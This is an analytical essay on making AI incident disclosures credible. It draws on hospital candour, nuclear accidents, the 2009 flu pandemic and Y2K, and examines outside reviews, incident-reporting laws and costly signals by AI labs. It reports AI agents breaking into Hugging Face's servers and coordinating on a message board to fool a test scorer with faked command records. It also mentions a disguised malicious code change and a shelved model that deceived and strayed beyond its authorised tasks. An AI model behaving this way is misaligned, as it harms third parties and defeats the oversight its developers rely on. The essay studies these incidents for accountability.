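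Staff reported 2,660 incidents to the hospital's risk managers in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008. The programme can't be the only cause of the growth, since the number had already risen from 360 in 1998. But openness with patients evidently didn't stop staff from reporting. Anyone who saw only the incident figures would have thought the hospital was becoming far more dangerous, while patients were in fact suing it less.

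Evidence from Massachusetts is less striking than the Michigan result but more reliable. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four hospitals that adopted similar programmes with others that did not. Trends in new claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, and liability trends did not worsen at any of them.

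An apology alone does not produce this effect. Many American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found that these laws made lawsuits more likely and payments larger for doctors who don't regularly perform surgery, probably because an apology can alert patients to mistakes they would never have noticed. Michigan's patients got an investigation and an offer of money as well as an apology. An AI laboratory that only announces an incident is closer to a doctor who only apologises.

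Hospitals have had this evidence for years, but Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) write in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* that few organisations practise candour reliably, and that staff still fear lawsuits, damaged reputations and painful conversations. The United Kingdom and the Australian state of Victoria have made candour a legal duty, but Benjamin and Gallagher worry that such mandates can turn it into box-ticking.

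When an AI laboratory knows whom it has harmed, as OpenAI knew with Hugging Face, it could copy Michigan's offer of compensation. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) lists the perception of a cover-up among the reasons injured patients go to lawyers, and a company whose servers an agent has broken into may well react the same way. However, an AI company's admission can also advertise how powerful its model is, so it is less clearly a sacrifice than a hospital's admission that it left a sponge in a patient. Paying the victim would make the company's sacrifice clearer.

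### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Early on March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped and part of the reactor core melted. That morning the state's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, relayed the company's assurance that everything was under control. By late afternoon he told reporters that the situation was more complex than the company had first led the state to believe.

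Two days later, federal officials mistook a radiation reading taken directly above the plant for one taken beyond its boundary, and recommended an evacuation. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area. Over the weekend, government experts warned that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, then realised it contained too little oxygen to do so.

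People who heard these contradictory statements could reasonably suspect that somebody was lying. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate concluded that the public had been badly informed, but it found no systematic attempt at a cover-up. Some officials were confused themselves. Matters improved once the White House sent Harold Denton, a senior federal nuclear regulator, to the site and made him the main source of information. Contradictory statements are therefore weak evidence of deceit when several organisations are trying to explain an accident that none of them understands. They are still harmful, because people can't tell which statement to act on.

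The accident had a precedent much like United's near miss. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also misread the danger at first but recovered in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send its customers clearer instructions. The company had not sent them when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island, 18 months after the Davis-Besse incident.

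After the Chernobyl reactor exploded early on April 26, 1986, the Soviet authorities told people far less than they knew. They evacuated the neighbouring city of Pripyat about 36 hours later, but announced the accident only on the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The announcement was a few sentences long and gave no advice. In the following weeks, many children drank milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. By 2005, doctors had found more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed when young, and United Nations scientists attributed a substantial share of them to the iodine. An immediate warning about milk would have prevented some of these cancers.

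The Soviet Union's later candour was also incomplete. In August 1986 its experts impressed a meeting in Vienna with a long, detailed account that blamed the Chernobyl accident mainly on the plant's operators. In 1992 the international advisers who had accepted that explanation revised it and gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Its control rods could briefly increase the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down, and Soviet engineers had seen this happen at another plant in 1983. The Soviet description of the events proved more reliable than the explanation of their causes, as was also true of the AI incidents of 2026.

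### A shared scale of severity

In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) so that officials could quickly tell the public how serious an event was. Its levels run from 1 to 7, and each is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island is rated 5 and Chernobyl 7. An event can be rated for harming people or the environment, releasing radiation inside the plant, or defeating safety systems. Under the last criterion, a near miss can score as high as 3 even if no radiation escapes.

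Critics fault INES for letting each country rate its own events, often before it knows the facts. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at 4 in March 2011, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 in April, which made the early ratings look like reassurance. Critics also say the top level covers too wide a range of accidents. Japanese regulators estimated at the time that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl, but both are rated 7. The geophysicist David Smythe objected that INES confuses the size of a release with its consequences, and proposed a scale with no upper limit based only on the amount released. The International Atomic Energy Agency warns against using INES to compare countries' safety records, because countries don't all report minor events in the same way.

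Even a crude scale of this kind would help readers of AI disclosures. They could see that a false tip on a police website was far less serious than the Hugging Face break-in, however the companies described them. It would also be harder for a company to tell investors that an incident was historic and regulators that it was minor. The provision for defeated safety systems would be especially useful, since most AI incidents so far have done little physical harm.

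AI incidents are hard to rate because there is no agreed measure of their severity. Nuclear engineers can estimate a release in becquerels, a unit of radioactivity, even if they disagree about other aspects of its severity, but AI has no comparable unit. Specialists disagree about whether a staged blackmail attempt is an incident, and about how to compare a model that attacks one company with great skill to one that clumsily spams a hundred. The scale that Anthropic and other companies began drafting in 2026 covers only jailbreaks. Fukushima also suggests that early ratings should be given as a range, such as "4 to 7", so that a later increase doesn't look like an admission of wrongdoing.

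### The flu pandemic of 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza on June 11, 2009. Governments bought large stocks of vaccine, and some had signed contracts that took effect when WHO made the declaration. The disease was much milder than many had feared, and governments were left with millions of unused doses.

Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accused drug companies of influencing WHO to raise a false alarm. In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write WHO's guidance on pandemic flu had done paid work for the makers of flu drugs. WHO had not published those ties alongside the guidance. Until the pandemic was over, it also kept secret the names of most members of the committee that advised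 it on the declaration. In May 2009 it had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, which looked to critics like changing the criteria partway through.

A review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. It criticised WHO's secrecy about its advisers, its inconsistent descriptions of a pandemic, and its alert phases, which measured how far a virus had spread but not how sick it made people. WHO's director-general had appointed the committee, so a sceptic could question its independence. The committee's criticisms of WHO make a whitewash less likely, but finding no evidence of influence doesn't prove there was none.

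WHO's own words also count against the charge that it frightened governments into buying drugs. When Margaret Chan, the director-general, declared the pandemic, she said she expected it to be of moderate severity. The danger was also real. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year. That is similar to the toll of seasonal flu, except that about 80% of those who died were under 65.

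WHO could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing its advisers' interests during the 2009 flu pandemic. It could also have rated the virus's spread and severity separately. AI companies could similarly state how capable a model is separately from how much harm they expect. But an AI warning is harder to assess afterwards because the company often holds the only logs, whereas doctors and statisticians in many countries could count flu deaths without WHO's help. A company that warns about its own product also starts under more suspicion than WHO did, because WHO had no vaccine to sell.

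### Why an averted danger looks invented

Nobody can see directly what a successful precaution prevented, and this is also true when laboratories restrict AI models. NASA wrote that the accidents its own reporting system has prevented "are unknowable".

Suppose a reader thinks a warning is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, there is a 90% chance of disaster without precautions and a 10% chance with them. If it is false, there will be no disaster either way. When nobody takes precautions and nothing happens, the reader should lower the chance that the warning was true from 50% to about 9%. When people do take precautions and nothing happens, the chance falls only to about 47%. Critics who cite only the lack of a disaster treat it as strong evidence against the warning, which it would be only if people had ignored the warning.

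By the same arithmetic, people who issue warnings can't cite the absence of disaster as proof that their precautions worked, because there would also have been no disaster if they had invented the danger.

The "millennium bug", or Y2K, is the standard example of a warning later dismissed as hype. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, few serious failures followed on January 1, 2000, and many people decided that the threat had been a hoax. The sceptics' best evidence was that countries such as Italy and Russia, which had prepared much less, also had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries also benefited from software that companies elsewhere had repaired, and Russia depended less on computers. Programmers had also found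 and documented real faults before the deadline.

Records of this kind can also help settle arguments about AI. Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview led companies to repair flaws in their software. Researchers can install the unrepaired versions on an isolated network and see whether the model can break in. This test would show whether the flaws were dangerous, but not how many criminals would have found and used them if Anthropic had released the model in April.

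## Outside checks, legal duties and costly actions in AI

Researchers can test a model against old software, but they can't find out what a laboratory's staff knew or what its logs contain unless they are given access. Since 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside reviewers, on terms the companies largely set.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, for an outside assessment, according to Fortune (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. On August 26, they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which is 91 pages long, while OpenAI's own report is 37. METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

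OpenAI chose the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13. The agreement also limited the team to seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they cooperated, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own inquiry were out of scope. The team therefore had no mandate to ask why staff had let the test continue after the alert of June 27, the question that matters most to the charge of negligence. The team also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so it can't have vouched for the report.

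The researchers saw more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI had at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of intrusion. When the researchers noted in a draft that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set. They then tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. This test would probably have exposed a large batch of missing transcripts, but OpenAI had supplied the messages too.

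The team couldn't query the main model, which ran about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it, even for its own researchers. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to analyse them. In one case, its analysis didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change, and the team couldn't rule out that the model's output was deliberately misleading.

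The team found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for clues to how the test would be scored, not for its answers. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, but all the fakes the team found were small and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, adds in a summary titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Investigators who wanted to alarm people would have been tempted to leave that out.

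### Doubts about the reviewers' independence

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI on September 9 in which he cited a New York Times report that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit" and supplied data from only one week. The one-week claim is essentially right, since nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 to 13. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way, according to Fortune (2026).

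OpenAI also had some control over what the team published. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, although the team's private report had more than a hundred. The team could tell readers whether the redactions mattered, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted.

METR admitted in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators. It wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. The report may therefore be too mild, so its findings against OpenAI deserve more trust than its praise for OpenAI's openness.

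METR also has a reason to make incidents sound dramatic. Donations fund it, and donors who fear AI may give more when agents do something spectacular. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, partly to investigate AI incidents, according to METR's *Updates*. Critics can also dismiss outsiders' findings as criti-hype. Fortune reported that when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message boards as AI "civilizations", critics said this drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility.

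METR wants more access than it had at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. That work covers part of what the August agreement left out, but it did not test the arrangements that failed in the summer, only the system OpenAI had by autumn.

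### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe. It gave METR both the full and redacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the redactions were small, clearly marked and reasonable. Without such a check, readers can't tell whether a company removed a passage to protect a trade secret or to hide something embarrassing.

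METR also interviewed staff and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the work behind it. METR agreed that the risk was low, but an earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. After Anthropic revised its report, 3 significant and 9 minor problems remained. METR published both sets of numbers, which is some answer to a sceptic who might call this a negotiation.

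METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May 2026, it wrote of another Anthropic risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026).

Some of these agreements allowed Anthropic to block publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed or redacted their work but did neither. That is reassuring about their review, but a veto makes the published reviews harder to trust as a group, because readers may never hear about one that the company blocked.

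Anthropic gave up the veto in a new agreement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, promised METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions in categories fixed in advance and decides what falls into them. The company has compared the evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners are appointed by a government, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

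The first big test of deeper access concerned the speed of Anthropic's research, not an incident. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up their own research.

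The assessment was still useful, because METR had read Anthropic's private risk report as well as the public one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version said the speedup might plausibly have exceeded that factor. Someone who had read only the public version could not have known that Anthropic was less sure in private. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

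METR was also due to review Anthropic's hacking-exercise incidents. METR's list of updates up to November 5 includes no report on them, but it also leaves out the Hugging Face investigation, so a report may exist.

### What victims can confirm

Victims can look at their own records without the AI company's permission. OpenAI had no say over Hugging Face's first notice, because neither company yet knew OpenAI's models were responsible.

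But victims see only their own part of an incident. Hugging Face could describe what the intruders did but guessed wrong about the kind of model they ran on. The Philadelphia police could confirm when Claude's tip arrived, but they didn't notice it until Anthropic told them. A victim's account can also become less independent, as when OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's later post-mortem.

| Account | Who chose the reviewer | Records | The AI company's control | Main finding |
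|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Anthropic | Full and redacted reports, internal documents, interviews | Kept some of its answers to METR private | Sabotage risk was low, but some arguments were overconfident |
| Hugging Face, July 16, 2026 | Nobody; the victim investigated itself | Its own systems | None | AI agents had broken in, model unknown |
| METR and Redwood, August 2026 | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, nine researchers | Set the dates and could redact anything non-public | About 700 agents joined the attack |
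| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic | Unreleased test scores, training data on progress, interviews | Redacted most of the best evidence | Research was probably going about twice as fast |

### What the laws require

A legal duty to report gives a company less choice over what it discloses and when. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

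| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or some kinds of deception by a model | Broadly similar to California's | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
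| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in an emergency | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publicity | Confidential, with an anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the new office | Authorities must protect confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

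The rules for high-risk systems will generally give companies 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 in the most disruptive cases. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The threat of a penalty gives readers some reason to believe a company's claims on that subject, though a million dollars is a small sum for the largest laboratories. The ban doesn't cover exaggeration about lesser incidents.

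### Models that never leave the laboratory

Product laws usually apply when a company puts something on the market, but a laboratory's most capable model may be unavailable to outsiders. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it may have been exempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for 5% of the attack, was already on sale, so a regulator might have had to base its case on that model. Even then, the regulator would have had to show that break-ins and stolen data amounted to one of the harms listed in the Act.

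California's law does cover unreleased models, because it applies to any model trained with enough computing power. The largest developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But because nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face attack, the law's duty to report incidents would probably apply only if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

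Blumenthal wrote that the agents in the incident were worried about being caught and coordinated to avoid detection, but METR and Redwood found that they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. A lawyer could argue either that the scorer was one of OpenAI's controls or that cheating on a test is far less serious than a catastrophe. When a duty depends on such a fine distinction, a company can stay silent without obviously breaking the law.

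In July 2026, soon after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office, argues for such a switch, saying that a human who had done what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. But OpenAI's staff could already have stopped the test on June 27, and they let it run. A switch would have helped only if someone had been required to use it, or if an outsider had known enough to order its use.

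Other proposals focus on finding out what happened. Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require independent audits. Legal scholars quoted by Common Dreams want an agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes and can demand records and require operators to preserve wreckage. They would limit the new agency's inquiries to defined incidents and protect some confidential information. Such an agency could have set its own dates and questions for an investigation at OpenAI. In September IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought Congress was unlikely to pass an AI safety law before the November election. The draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October would override some of the state laws.

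### Deadlines and confidential reports

A fixed deadline makes the timing of a report less informative about motive. Suppose a publicity-seeking company makes 40% of its disclosures in the week before a product launch, while a company with no such aim makes 10% of its disclosures then by chance. A reader who considers the two kinds of company equally likely, and sees a disclosure in that week, should put the chance of publicity-seeking at 80%. If a law forced both to publish 15 days after discovery, they would disclose before a launch equally often, and the reader should stay at 50%. Because a publicity-seeking company could no longer choose the date, critics could no longer treat the date as evidence against an honest one.

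The present laws don't achieve this, because they set a deadline for telling the government but let the company choose when to tell the public. The deadlines also run from discovery. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after it says it discovered the incident. That would meet a 15-day limit but miss a 72-hour one, and neither limit would have shortened the 72 days before discovery. A deadline also gives companies a stronger reason to date discovery as late as they can.

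Confidential filing may make companies more candid with regulators, but the public can't use the filings to judge the companies. A company can truthfully say it has informed the authorities without letting anyone compare what it told them with what it told its customers. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki episode, for example, but that doesn't show whether the report was candid. Readers also can't tell whether a silent company has had no incidents or has reported them confidentially.

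California's yearly summaries will give the public some information, but they won't name laboratories, so readers won't be able to tell which ones are honest and which are careless. A rise in the number of reported incidents will be as hard to interpret as it is in aviation. Most of the people Verasight polled wanted mandatory disclosure of safety-test results, and confidential reports may not satisfy them.

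### The model OpenAI shelved

A company can also support a warning by giving something up. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

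OpenAI lost some sales and some of the value of its work on the model, but probably not much. It already had a new model on sale, GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched on September 3. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most about two months longer for an improvement.

Judged as a costly signal, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that the model did badly in the tests, because a company that shelved a sound model would lose sales for nothing. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts safety ahead of profit. Few businesses would pay for an agent that deceives them, so a company that cared only about money might have shelved it too.

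OpenAI also said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases in general. That claim is less persuasive than the loss of a particular model, because outsiders rarely know when a company would otherwise have released something.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue.

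How convincing this signal is depends on how much a laboratory loses by delaying. Suppose a delay sets any laboratory back by 60 points, and looking responsible is worth 20. A laboratory with weak security also saves 50 by fixing the holes before they cause an accident, so it gains 10 overall. A laboratory that only wants praise would lose 40, so it wouldn't delay. But if a delay sets laboratories back by only 10, the one that only wants praise would gain 10 by delaying, and readers couldn't infer anything about a laboratory's security or sincerity from the announcement.

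The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is 5 to 7% of the delay's length, so the delay looks weak as a safety measure. But the estimate measures when the danger arrives, not how much Anthropic loses by delaying. Anthropic gives up little if the effect is small because it can make up most of the lost time, but if the effect is small because rivals will carry on regardless, Anthropic could fall well behind them.

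Anthropic announced two other restrictions that may also be costly. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which could cost more than the training delay because it holds back sales. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If a new model would raise the pace of research from 2 to 2.2 times the old rate, the wait would lose 2.8 days' work at the old rate, or about 1.3 days' work at the new one. That loss is modest, but it would be larger if new models sped up research more.

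The delay is also hard to verify, because laboratories rarely publish when they plan to start training. If the chips or the data weren't going to be ready before January anyway, Anthropic gave up nothing. METR's staff in the company's offices might be able to check the original schedule. But Anthropic includes information about computing power and training in what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish, so the public might have to take METR's word for what it found.
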